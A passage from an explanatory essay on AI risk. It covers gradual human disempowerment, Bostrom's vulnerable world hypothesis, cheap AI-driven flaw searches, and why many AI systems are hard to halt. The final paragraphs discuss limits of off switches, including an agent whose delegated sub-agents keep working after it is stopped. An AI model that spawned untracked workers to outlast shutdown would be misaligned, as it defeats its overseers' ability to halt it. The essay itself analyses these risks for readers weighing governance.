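4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the earlier changes harder to reverse.

People could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked. They might still get richer for a long time, through shares or government payments. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs. More competitors make this worse, because a single owner could decide to slow down, but if one company among ten did so, it would lose its customers.

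The argument holds only if all of these changes continue for a long time without people reversing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people can realistically take them back. Workers who lose their jobs can still vote, at least at first, and might elect a government that taxes AI heavily or bans it from some kinds of work.

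Kulveit and colleagues argue that each protection depends on the others. Voters could defend people's wages, but companies with more money and better persuaders would be trying to sway those voters. This seems a plausible account of how people could lose influence, but a less convincing reason to think they would never regain it. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough.

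### When one failure is enough

Spreading powerful systems also puts them in the hands of more people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Nobody knew in advance that real atomic bombs would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

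Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and governing itself. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. At present, governments can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law in secret, and nothing reliably makes countries cooperate when their security is at stake. A few people would also destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If 100 million people had the means to do it and one in ten million of them wanted to, there would be ten attempts.

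This is the left-hand column of the table, where any one failure is fatal. Bostrom thinks it is an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it isn't. AI could matter a great deal here because existing abilities become cheap so quickly. Genewein and colleagues imagine a world where almost anyone could spend a few dollars on a run like the one that found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux.

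Defenders would have the same tools as attackers. A programmer who finds a flaw can repair it for everyone who installs the fix, so many independent searchers might make software safer overall. But a new biological virus can spread around the world before anyone has made a vaccine. Whether wide access is safe therefore depends on the ability. A government could reasonably let everyone use AI to look for flaws in their own programs while restricting help with biology.

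Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world would be constant surveillance of everyone and a much stronger global government. Both would concentrate power far more than anything AI companies have done so far. A government able to stop every terrorist could also stop every political opponent, and its mistakes would affect the whole world at once. People who distribute AI to avoid tyranny might then need a tyranny to survive the results, but it would be foolish to set one up before anyone had shown that the danger was real.

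Stopping many systems is also harder than stopping one. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, can't halt another company's models or an open-weight model running on someone's own computer. An international agreement could give each government an off switch for the data centres on its territory, but every government would have to use its switch. A government that feared falling behind might wait to see whether the others did.

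Even a single agent may be hard to stop completely once it can delegate work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an off switch for a network has to track every task an agent has passed on. If an agent has given work to forty others before somebody stops it, those forty will carry on unless someone has kept a list of them and uses it to stop them too.
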